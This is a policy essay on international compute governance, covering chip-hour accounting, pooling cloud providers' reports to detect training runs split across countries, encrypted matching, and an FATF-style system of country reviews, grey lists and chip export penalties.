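Self-reporting would tell a government about owners willing to comply, but the government would still need a way to check their figures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a form of compute accounting to check them. The owner keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors verify the entries, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow an undeclared run.

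For example, 10,000 H100s provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million at 40 per cent utilisation. If inspectors confirm that 16 million were used for inference, the remaining 5.6 million would be too few for that run at 40 per cent utilisation but enough at 55 per cent, when it would take 5.1 million. Inspectors should therefore assume the highest utilisation a skilled developer could reach. They also need a way to confirm the 16 million. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, but admit that one would be hard to create.

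Electricity records can help show that a cluster exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the demand of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, but also warns that a load of this size does not identify a building as an AI facility. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), training is harder to recognise at a building's meter than at the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids that problem and does not depend on the owner's software, but somebody has to install it and protect it from interference.

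Chips could eventually measure their own work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes built-in meters that would give a regulator more confidence that a report came from the hardware itself. H100s already count their operations, but these counters are designed for finding faults and are not secure against tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

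Until then, governments would have to rely mostly on paperwork and visits. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and a register of chip sales. An owner could file the same form as a cloud company, and the regulator could compare it with chip invoices and electricity bills. If the invoices showed 10,000 chips but the owner reported no large training runs, an inspector would at least know which building to visit and what to ask.

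## Pooling reports in an international agency

Suppose a customer rents 12,000 H100s for 90 days from a provider in Ireland and places identical orders with providers in Japan and Malaysia. At 40 per cent utilisation, each provider supplies about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If all three countries set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, no provider files a report, even though the three orders total about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No government has the figures to calculate that total, but an international agency could if it collected reports of such orders from all three countries.

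*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine areas of AI policy and finds that oversight of compute providers is among those where countries would gain most from acting together. One of its criteria is regulatory arbitrage, which means moving business to wherever the rules are lightest. A customer who splits an order can get round the rules even if they are equally strict everywhere.

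### Structuring, from cash to compute

One attempt to avoid the $10,000 cash report reached the US Supreme Court. In 1988 a gambler named Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno, Nevada, $160,000 and came to pay with $100,000 in cash. The staff told him they would have to report a cash payment of that size, and they lent him a limousine. He used it to visit local banks and bought a cashier's cheque for less than $10,000 at each, so no bank had to report the transaction.

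In 1986, Congress made it a crime to structure cash transactions, which means splitting them to avoid reporting requirements. The Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's structuring conviction in 1994 because the government had to prove that he knew structuring was illegal, and Congress dropped that requirement the same year. Intent would be even harder to judge with compute, since developers have honest reasons to use several providers. One provider may not have enough chips, or the developer may want protection against an outage. It would be simpler to leave splitting legal and require the total to be reported.

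An agency can add up a customer's orders across providers only if the providers report orders well below 10²⁶ FLOP. If they reported everything above 10²⁵, all three orders would reach the agency, and a customer would have to split a 10²⁶ run among at least ten providers to keep it from being reported. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would raise that number to a hundred, but it would also create many more files on ordinary companies.

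Distance makes it harder to train one model at all three sites at once, but may not prevent it. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could together do a large run, and that anyone evading an international limit would probably try this. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that such training will become possible with very little loss of efficiency.

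Like one provider's records, the pooled total is only an upper limit on the size of any single run. It also depends on utilisation, and at 30 per cent the three orders come to 8.3 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. A total above 10²⁶ is therefore a reason to question the customer, but it doesn't prove on its own that any run crossed the threshold.

### One order's path through the pool

Before the job starts in Osaka, the Japanese provider files the report described in the previous section with the Japanese government. The Japanese authority checks the report and sends the agency only the details needed to calculate the total: an identifier for the customer and its ultimate parent, the data centre, the type of chip, the chip-hours and the dates. The ownership documents and the stated purpose stay in Japan.

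The agency then has to recognise that three reports concern the same customer. The Irish order may be in the parent company's name, the Japanese one in a subsidiary's name, written in Japanese characters, and the Malaysian one in a reseller's name. Comparing names would probably miss the connection. If every report carried the Legal Entity Identifier of the ultimate parent, the agency could easily match them, but if a customer hid its parent from one provider, the agency would leave that provider's report out of the customer's total. The agency might also mistake two unrelated start-ups for one customer because they have the same majority investor.

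Next the agency adds up the compute, preferably in chip-hours, which don't depend on each provider's guess at utilisation. Each order is about 26 million chip-hours, so the three total 78 million, more than the roughly 70 million needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at a standard 40 per cent utilisation. The agency must also avoid counting the same chips twice. If the Malaysian company was reselling the chips in Osaka, the customer has 24,000 chips, not 36,000, and the total is 7.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The agency would see this from the data-centre field in the report.

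With reports filed in advance, the agency could raise an alert before any training began. If providers reported only compute already used, the total would not pass 10²⁶ until day 82 of 90, leaving little time to act.

The alert goes to the three governments. One of them, most naturally that of the country where the developer is based, has to take charge and ask the customer whether the orders serve one model or several. If the customer shows, for example, that two of the clusters were running a public chatbot, the authorities close the case and, ideally, delete the match. If the customer admits that the orders serve a single training run, the developer's duties depend on national law. If the customer won't answer, the governments could tell their providers to suspend service where their laws allow it. The agency needs no power over the customer for any of these steps.

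### Three ways to compare the records

Governments could compare their records without handing all of them to one agency. The table describes three designs and how each would handle the orders in Ireland, Japan and Malaysia.

| Design | Who holds the records | What others learn | Would it catch the three orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central database | The agency, for every reported customer | Governments see whatever the access rules allow | Yes, if the agency matches the identities |
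| Exchange between national units | Each government, for its own providers | A government sees what another sends it, usually on request | Only if somebody has a reason to ask all three |
| Encrypted matching | Each government; the agency holds coded identifiers | The governments concerned learn that a customer's total is too high | Yes, if all three use exactly the same identifier |

A central database is the easiest to build and search. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing global AI governance* proposes something close to it, a Global Compute Registry to which owners of large clusters in member states would report the clusters' location and capacity, as well as changes of possession, especially transfers to a country outside the scheme. Analysts with access to all the data can look for patterns nobody specified in advance, such as a group of new companies that all rent from the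 same address. The drawback is that a thief who gained the same access would also get all the data.

The main example of exchange between national units is the Egmont Group, a network of more than 170 financial intelligence units. These are the government offices that receive banks' reports on suspicious transactions. Each unit keeps its data in its own country and can ask another unit about a named person or company through a secure channel. It generally needs permission to pass the answer on.

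This kind of exchange is better suited to the follow-up, when an investigator already has a name. In the example, the Irish authority sees only one order, which is legal, and has no reason to ask Japan about it. Even if Ireland and Japan compared their lists every week, their two orders would total 7.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still below the threshold, so somebody has to combine all three orders.

Encrypted matching would let governments find the common customer without showing each other their lists. The usual method is private set intersection. Suppose Ireland and Japan each turn a customer's identifier into a number, x, by the same public procedure. Ireland chooses a secret number a, and Japan chooses a secret number b. Ireland sends xᵃ to Japan, which raises it to the power b. Japan sends xᵇ to Ireland, which raises it to the power a. The order makes no difference:

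(xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ = xᵃᵇ

The final numbers match if both countries have the same customer. Otherwise they differ, and neither country learns who the other's customer is. The real calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to work back to the secret exponents.

To let the agency add up each customer's compute across many countries, every government in turn could apply its own secret exponent to the customer's identifier. The agency would receive the resulting code, which no single government could have produced, together with a number of chip-hours. It would add the chip-hours for each code and, when a total was too high, send the report numbers back to the governments that filed the reports. Each government would then look up its own customer. Very few companies rent 36,000 chips, so the agency's staff might guess the name from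 the amount. Another form of encryption, which allows a computer to add encrypted numbers without decrypting them, could hide the amounts as well.

The technique has a precedent among the EU's financial intelligence units, whose FIU.net system can compare coded lists of names and show a unit only that another one has a match. For compute, its main weakness is that it only matches identical identifiers. An analyst might connect two spellings of a company's name, but the encrypted versions would look unrelated. A dishonest government could also enter the identifiers of every leading AI company, whether or not they were customers in that country, and learn which of them were renting compute abroad. The agency could limit this by accepting only entries that a provider had digitally signed, though a government might still be able to pressure the provider.

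### Three proposals for international reporting

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued for pooling reports through an international reporting regime for both AI developers and compute providers (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits*, 2024). Such a regime would help governments detect developers who spread a training run across providers and countries to avoid scrutiny.

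Trager expected customers to worry about confidentiality, and suggested using techniques that preserve privacy and reporting only metadata where possible. Metadata means facts about the job, such as its size and dates, rather than its code and data. He added that providers already have technical and legal means of detecting crimes such as unauthorised cryptocurrency mining on their machines. He accepted that governments might need certain exceptions for national security. The pool would still need a customer identifier, coded or not, because size and dates alone would not connect the order in Osaka with the one in Ireland.

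Belfield has a larger institution in mind. His International AI Agency would set standards for frontier AI, monitor compliance and share the benefits of the technology, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear energy. He expects it to grow in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test the next generation of frontier models.
2. The institutes build up their international network and share information, for example that a company intends to start training on 1 September.
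3. Governments agree on common safeguards at the AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor compliance, at first by comparing companies' publications with the rules and with independent findings, and it tries out remote monitoring.
5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

Pooled reports from compute providers would fit between the second and fourth phases. Belfield suggests that governments collect limited, aggregated information about data centres and cloud jobs and share it with each other, starting with technical working groups on what to report. He also suggests that auditors of the largest data centres within each country receive continuing, anonymised usage reports. He cites one method in which auditors send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing about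 the content of the work.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would go much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt the development of AI that could surpass humans at every cognitive task, which they think would probably lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and the size of each run would determine what a developer could do:

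| Size of the run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | A report before the run starts, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars |

Further training of existing models would be banned at a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP. Under these rules, the customer with three providers would have no reason to split its order, since each of the three parts would still be 37 times the limit.

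Under the draft, governments would also report far more than metadata. They would give the agreement's technical body all training code and data, under supervision, with an estimate of the FLOP. Every cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would go on a register within 120 days. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days with the location, number and type of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even at 50 per cent utilisation with 8-bit numbers.

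They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist, and sketch a gradual path towards it. In the second stage, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs above an agreed threshold and each year exchange confidential lists of data-centre locations and capacities. Other countries could join later by using the same reporting format. This stage resembles Trager and Belfield's proposal, and governments could adopt it without accepting the ban.

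### A target for spies

A pool of reports would be valuable to foreign intelligence services and rival companies. Even a short record can show that a developer has reserved 36,000 chips until March. A competitor could use it to estimate roughly when the next model will appear, and a thief could use it to identify buildings that may contain the model. The institute's draft would create a much more valuable target because the pool would include the code and data for every permitted run above 10²² FLOP. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that even staff who move between a regulator and a competing company, or from one country to another, could cause harm because of what they know.

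The agency could reduce the danger by holding less information. It doesn't need code or training data to add up chip-hours, and with encrypted matching it wouldn't need names until a total was too high. It could also delete a report some months after the run ended, but would have to keep a running total long enough to catch a customer who split the work over time. Scher and colleagues propose letting reviewers see code and data at the training site and forbidding inspectors from removing storage devices. They also point to the IAEA, whose staff have a duty of confidentiality and face criminal penalties for leaks.

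Two versions of the institute's draft treaty differ on which governments may read the pooled reports. The full draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. In the version on the website If Anyone Builds It, the agency keeps declared runs confidential and informs members only if it finds that a run has violated the treaty. Full access would give the United States and China more confidence that the agency had missed nothing. But a French or Japanese developer would have good reason to prefer the website version, because the full draft would send its plans to the two governments whose companies it competes with.

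Belfield lists fear of Chinese espionage among the reasons an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China. Limiting membership to allies would reduce the risk of espionage but not eliminate it. Belfield noted that in 2024 no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. An agency that held all these companies' plans would need to reach a higher level than any of them had.

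### Military work and commercial secrets

Major military powers are unlikely to tell a foreign agency how their armed forces and intelligence services use computing power, so some exemption is almost certain. A broad exemption, however, could make the agency's total far too low. If the Malaysian government exempted the third order in the example as defence work, the agency would count only 7.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and raise no alert. Commercial AI developers also sell to defence ministries, so a government could describe a company's main training run as military to keep it out of the pool.

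A narrower exemption could cover only facilities that a government owns and uses solely for defence. Commercial clouds would still report all their large orders, with a coded identifier for sensitive ones. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would make it easier to determine which facilities are exempt. A government could also declare the total number of AI chips in its exempt facilities without giving their location or purpose. Other members would then know how much computing power the reports left out.

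Scher and colleagues prefer lighter checks at sensitive sites to a full exemption. These sites would rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. The researchers admit that different rules for different sites could weaken support for the agreement if members thought this was unfair. The country with the most military data centres would benefit most.

Providers object for commercial reasons. At $2 per chip-hour, each of the three orders is worth about $52 million, and no cloud company wants its competitors to know that it has such a customer or how much capacity it has left. Competition authorities also dislike companies sharing this information, because companies that know each other's customers and capacity can more easily keep prices up. Reporting to a government under a legal duty avoids most of this difficulty, as long as one provider's information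 doesn't reach another. The Japanese authority should tell the provider in Osaka only that it has a question about the provider's customer. Explaining that the customer was also renting in Ireland and Malaysia would reveal two competitors' business.

### What the reports leave out

An agency can add up only what governments and companies send it. If its total for a customer is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that may be all the customer used, or another provider may have failed to report. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China have all adopted measures that rely on developers' self-reporting, and argues that these do not replace outside verification.

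The IAEA's experience in Iraq shows how serious the gap between declared and actual nuclear activity can be. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gave inspectors wider rights to look for undeclared material. Intelligence from member countries also helped. It led the agency to demand a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, which North Korea refused.

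For compute, an agency could start by comparing reports with other records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking advanced chips from factory to user, with a global registry and customer checks, as part of a system for halting very large training runs. It does not assume that the political will for such a system exists yet. Even without the power to halt runs, the agency could use a registry to find unreported large clusters, as a national regulator would use chip invoices. It would still miss smuggled chips kept off the registry and chips in countries outside the pool.

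Larger data centres are also easier to find. Scher and colleagues think one with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect one with fewer than 100 to be very difficult to find. Each of the three clusters in the example would therefore be hard to hide. A developer who spread the same chips over 36 sites might escape notice, though training across so many sites might not work.

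Physical inspection is the most direct response, and it needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Inspectors could also make split training harder by having the chips arranged in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group but only a slow one to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, but it couldn't exchange data with other groups fast enough to train a large model efficiently. Interviews and whistleblower protection would help inspectors find sites they didn't know about.

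Inspections also raise concerns about secrecy. Belfield notes that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. He proposes limiting visits to the largest clusters, where inspectors would check randomly chosen chips or racks only for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot yet reliably verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need special verification hardware in the data centres and, as in Scher and Thiergart's proposal, a separate data centre that all sides trust.

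The rules for ordering an inspection may matter as much as the technology. Under the institute's draft, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and inspectors could make at most 20 such visits a year in any one country. But the executive council would have to approve each visit unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection that one member requests goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it, although no member is known to have ever requested one.

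Belfield notes that the IAEA took about thirteen years from its founding to agree on its inspection model. A compute agency would probably also begin with reports alone. During that time it could catch customers who split their orders among honest providers, but it would have little chance of detecting a training run that a government was helping to hide.

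## Reviewing countries: the anti-money-laundering model

A government could promise to apply common rules to its compute providers, write the rules into law and then never inspect a provider. An international agency that only received reports might not notice for years. Bank regulators have dealt with the same problem since the 1990s by sending officials from other countries to check enforcement.

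### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Its 40 Recommendations include standards for checking customers and for relying on another bank's checks. They are not a treaty, and no court can make a country follow them. Each country writes them into its own law, and FATF or an affiliated regional body reviews the result. More than 200 jurisdictions belong to this network, according to FATF's summary of its June 2026 meeting (FATF, 2026).

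FATF calls its review a mutual evaluation. Its procedures, updated in October 2024 (FATF, 2024), call for a team of five or six assessors, drawn mainly from member governments, with at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. The country under review sends its laws and data at least seven months before the team visits. Around the same time, other members can comment on how well the country has cooperated with them. After the visit, three reviewers from countries not represented on the team check the draft, and the members debate and adopt it at their full meeting, the plenary.

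The report contains two sets of grades. Assessors grade technical compliance from "compliant" to "non-compliant", based on whether the country has the laws and institutions that each Recommendation requires. They grade effectiveness from "high" to "low", based on whether the system achieves 11 outcomes. A country with excellent laws and no prosecutions should do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness.

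The grades then determine how closely FATF monitors the country. The table lists some of the criteria in the 2024 procedures. In the table, "weak" means either "partially compliant" or "non-compliant."

| Treatment | Grades that lead to it, for example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Regular follow-up | Good grades on laws and results | The country reports its own progress after three years |
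| Enhanced follow-up | One "non-compliant" grade, or one "low" outcome | Experts from other members analyse its progress after three years |
| Referral to the group that prepares the public lists | Weak grades on 15 Recommendations, or "low" on six outcomes | A year of observation, then possible listing |

A country is also referred if it gets weak grades on three of six core Recommendations. Half of the six cover customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions, which are similar to the duties proposed for compute providers.

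Members contribute mostly staff time to the system. Each must supply assessors and reviewers, and FATF will charge any member that has not supplied its share by June 2031. A full round of evaluations takes six years, and countries have three years to correct the faults identified in their reports, according to FATF's (2022) summary of the rules.

FATF keeps two public lists. The black list still contains North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. *International cooperation* (2026), a page by Finland's financial regulator, Finanssivalvonta, explains that FATF wants countries to end their banks' relationships with North Korean banks and close any North Korean branches. The grey list is for countries that have agreed to correct serious faults under closer monitoring. FATF does not require banks to apply extra checks to customers from these countries, and it discourages them from cutting off whole groups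 of customers.

### Monaco's four years

Monaco's case began with an evaluation by MONEYVAL, a Council of Europe body that reviews many European countries on FATF's model. MONEYVAL adopted its report in December 2022. A diagram from Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) shows the usual steps after a bad report. The country has a year to improve. If serious faults remain, FATF drafts an action plan with the country, the government commits to it at a high political level, and the country joins the grey list.

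FATF added Monaco and Venezuela to its grey list in June 2024 and removed Jamaica and Türkiye, as Financial Institutions News (2024) reported. Monaco's action plan called for more seizures of criminal property, stronger penalties for breaking company-ownership rules, and more resources for judges and prosecutors. In February 2026, Monaco still had objectives to meet and was recruiting two more prosecutors, according to Monaco Life's *Financial watchdog recognises Monaco improvements but calls for sanctions boost*.

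Before FATF removes a country from its grey list, a team visits to confirm that the reforms are working and likely to last. *FATF update on the list of monitored jurisdictions* (2026), from the advisory firm Rosemont, described such a visit as a likely next step for Monaco after the June meeting. By mid-October, FATF had found that Monaco had substantially completed its action plan (NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026)). FATF removed Monaco on 30 October (Brodie's *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality* (2026)). Monaco had been on the list for 28 months, and almost four years had passed since its evaluation.

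FATF asked for no extra checks, but other authorities pushed banks to take the list into account. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026) encourages firms to include grey-listed countries in their risk assessments. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the US Treasury's financial-crime unit gives American banks similar advice. The European Union went further in 2025 by putting Monaco on its own high-risk list, which requires European banks to apply extra checks.

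### What listing does to a country's money

The best-known estimate of the damage from grey-listing comes from a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, using machine learning to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for. They found that capital inflows were lower by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country was on the grey list.

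This effect is very large, and the list may not cause all of it. A corruption scandal or a weak government can frighten investors and also lead to bad grades, and statistical controls only partly correct for this.

Other studies found smaller effects or none. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki examined payment messages between banks for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, in 2016. The number of payments a country received from abroad fell by up to 10 per cent after grey-listing, while the number it sent did not change. Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro looked at 126 countries from 1996 to 2014 and found no general effect on international capital flows. The studies measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a government threatened with listing could not confidently use them to predict its losses.

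A country may still fear being put on FATF's list. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries brought their terrorist-financing laws into line with FATF's standard faster than other countries did, and she attributed part of this to pressure from banks and investors.

### More laws, but how much less crime?

FATF has been very successful at spreading laws but much less successful at getting results. In a 2022 review of its own work, it reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions under the 40 Recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. However, only about half the countries had the laws needed to identify the real owners of companies, and fewer than one in ten were identifying them effectively. A compute scheme would depend on this ownership information.

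Rough estimates suggest that the system catches only a small share of criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized or froze around 0.2 per cent of such money. That would be about $3.2 billion. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that authorities in the EU confiscated about 1.1 per cent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014.

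Compliance costs far more than the amount seized. The $274.1 billion cost that Egan and Heim quote for 2022 is about 86 times the UN's implied figure for seizures. However, the two figures are 13 years apart, and the cost estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services. Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, calculated a similar ratio in 2020, finding that compliance costs were more than a hundred times the criminal money recovered. Seizures are an incomplete measure of success, because the checks may also deter crimes and help investigations, and nobody knows how often they do. Even so, after three decades it is hard to show that the rules have much reduced money laundering.

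This record suggests that reviews and lists would probably persuade many countries to pass a customer-check law for compute. The checks might still miss a hidden training run, but finding one may be easier than finding laundered money. Banks search for a small number of criminal payments among billions of ordinary ones, while a compute supervisor might have only a few hundred large customers and could examine every file.

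### Who wants an AI version

Egan and Heim propose an intergovernmental organisation for AI compute controls, modelled on FATF. It would share information about risks and align standards and good practice among its members. Egan and Heim would start with diplomacy, particularly in countries with many data centres. If that failed, the United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries or companies that did not comply.

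*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) likewise uses FATF as a model for a body that would set AI standards and might monitor whether countries follow them. It groups FATF with the international organisations for aviation and shipping, which sometimes also check whether countries enforce their rules.

The most detailed plan comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions. National regulators would deal with the companies, which should make it harder for foreign officials to learn a developer's secrets. To earn a certificate, a country would need three kinds of licence in its law:

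- for developing and deploying models above a compute threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP;
- for companies that train models with more than a set amount of compute;
- for data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 advanced chips, and for the companies that operate them.

A licensed operator could not rent compute to an unlicensed AI company. It would also have to account for its chips and report customers who train frontier models. The two example figures are fairly consistent, since 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation need about a month to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

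Trager and colleagues model their proposed penalties on those in aviation and shipping. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The agency cannot ban airlines itself, but if American regulators conclude that a country falls short of the agency's standards, they can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Ports can similarly refuse or detain ships from countries that neglect shipping standards. Under the proposal for AI, certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and would not export advanced chips to those countries.

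A country would also have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Governments usually hesitate to punish another country because they lose trade by doing so, and each would prefer that another government did it. Under this plan, the restrictions would apply automatically, and a government that wanted to spare a friendly country would have to change its law. Trager and colleagues admit that such an agreement would be harder to start and could collapse if a major market left. Two of the 12 co-authors worked for Microsoft, a large compute provider that might benefit from the same rules everywhere.

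A country would be uncertified until it passed a review, whereas FATF puts a country on its grey list only after it fails one. No US ally appears to have a general customer-check law for compute, and the United States has none either, so requiring certification immediately would shut out nearly every country. A grey list would be easier to introduce, while certification would require giving countries several years to prepare.

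### Reviewing a country's cloud checks

No organisation has published a full method for evaluating cloud providers' checks, but one could be based on FATF's procedure. Suppose that Irish law already requires providers to verify customers who want large clusters, and that five experts from other countries review Ireland.

The team would begin with documents, checking that the law covers domestic customers and resellers as well as foreigners, and that the supervisor can inspect files and issue fines. It would also ask for inspection records, a sample of customer files with the names removed, and figures on chip imports. If Ireland had imported 60,000 advanced chips and providers' registers showed only 40,000, the team would ask about the other 20,000.

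In Dublin, the experts would interview the supervisor, several providers of different sizes, a reseller, and perhaps a customer that a provider had refused. Before the visit, they would ask other governments how long Ireland took to answer requests for customer files. FATF collects evidence such as Singapore's complaint about slow American help from its members seven months ahead.

Test purchases would show what providers do when they don't know anyone is watching. In a study published in 2012, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman used this method on firms that set up companies for clients. They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 of these firms around the world, asking for an untraceable company. In nearly half the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and firms in tax havens followed the rules better than firms in rich countries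 such as the United States. An evaluation that relied on laws and interviews could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

A tester could not rent a $14 million cluster, but could ask for a quotation through a company with a hidden foreign parent and see whether the provider found the parent before offering a contract. The Irish supervisor would have to approve the test, since using false documents might otherwise be a crime. If providers missed the parent in six of 20 tests, the measured failure rate would be 30 per cent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent. Ireland may not even have 20 suitable providers, so the team should treat the tests as one piece of evidence among several.

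Finally the experts would grade the laws and the results separately:

| Question | Evidence about the law | Evidence about results |
|---|---|---|
| Do providers know their real customers? | Rules on owners and resellers | Share of test orders in which the provider found the hidden parent |
| Do they report large training runs? | Threshold and deadlines | Reports compared with chip imports and electricity use |
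| Does the supervisor act on failures? | Powers to inspect and fine | Number of inspections and penalties |
| Does the country help others? | Legal power to share files abroad | Days taken to answer foreign requests |

Clear conditions for each grade would help different teams grade consistently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets such conditions for rating governments' rules for AI agents. A government reaches the second-highest tier if it has rules specific to agents, requirements on either permissions or oversight, and a record of regulatory action. The criteria for cross-border cooperation include joint investigations or enforcement assistance since 2024. These conditions are easy to verify, but a government could meet most of them even if its rules had little effect, so they are better suited to the second column of the table than the third.

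Qualified assessors may be hard to find. FATF can draw on thousands of officials who have supervised banks, but few governments employ anyone who has inspected a cluster of 10,000 chips. Many of the people who understand such clusters work for the companies under review.

Speed is another difficulty. FATF gives a country three years to correct its faults, and at the pace Egan and Heim reported, the largest training runs would grow at least eightfold in that time. A compute body could move faster because it would have fewer countries to cover. FATF normally discusses two or three reports at each of its three plenaries a year. At seven reports a year, a body that reviewed only the 20 countries with the most AI chips would finish a round in less than three years.

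### What a listed cloud would lose

FATF's grey list works mainly through correspondent banks. A bank in Monaco that wants to send dollars for a customer usually needs an account at a bank in New York. The New York bank earns modest fees from this but risks a large fine if the money turns out to be criminal. When the risk rises, the New York bank may ask more questions, charge more or close the account, without any government ordering it to.

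Cloud companies have no equivalent of a correspondent bank. A customer in Lagos can connect to a data centre in Johor over the internet without another cloud company handling the job. If Malaysia were put on a compute grey list, other countries would presumably stop recognising its providers' customer checks, so those providers' customers would face a new check when they rented elsewhere. Cautious customers might leave. Lenders might also hesitate, which could be a serious problem in Malaysia, where financing for new data centres has already stalled over US rules, but less so where a provider can pay for its own buildings.

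A listing might even attract some customers, because it would show a developer who wants to hide a training run which countries check least. A money launderer can use FATF's list the same way, but usually has to bring the money back through a respectable bank before spending it. The owner of a trained model can copy it out of the listed country and use it anywhere.

An AI cloud depends on foreign companies for its equipment. It needs new chips every few years to stay competitive, and replacements for those that fail. Most proposals for an AI version of FATF therefore make restricting access to chips the final step in enforcement.

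### Chips as the penalty

Belfield calls his version a Secure Chips Agreement and models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty for nuclear weapons. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if his proposed International AI Agency had certified their frontier-AI rules. He would start by giving every such chip a unique number and entering it in a registry. The next steps would be to track each change of owner and conduct random audits, then to add security features to the chips themselves, and finally to make chip imports depend on certification. Ansari later discussed the agreement as one way to use hardware controls to verify a treaty.

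Few companies could supply a country that lost access to advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, while each type of equipment and material on the nuclear suppliers' control list has six to 59 manufacturers. Customs officers can also inspect a crate of chips, but not a model sent across the border as data.

The penalty could come in stages, as FATF's does. Exporters might ship to a country in good standing without a licence for each order, apply for licences while it was on the grey list, and stop shipping if it was put on the black list. A country on the grey list would face delays and lose some investment before it lost its supply. This would also keep honest customers from losing service because of their supervisor's failures.

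The effect of such a list would depend on the United States, which already controls most of these exports for its own reasons. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips, so a country could pass its review and still be refused. Malaysia would have much less reason to pay for a good supervisor if Washington did not promise something in return, such as faster licences.

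A more basic problem is that a chip ban doesn't affect chips already installed. Suppose a country has 10,000 H100s when it goes on the black list. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months. The country would fall behind only as others bought better chips. If its largest cluster can do a run half the size of the world's largest today, and the largest runs double in size every year, in two years it will be able to do a run an eighth the size of the world's largest. A chip ban would not help a government worried about a dangerous run this winter, whereas a New York bank can close an account within days.

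The supplier might also cut off software updates or repairs. That would be faster, but customers everywhere might worry about buying equipment that a foreign government could disable, and some would look for another supplier.

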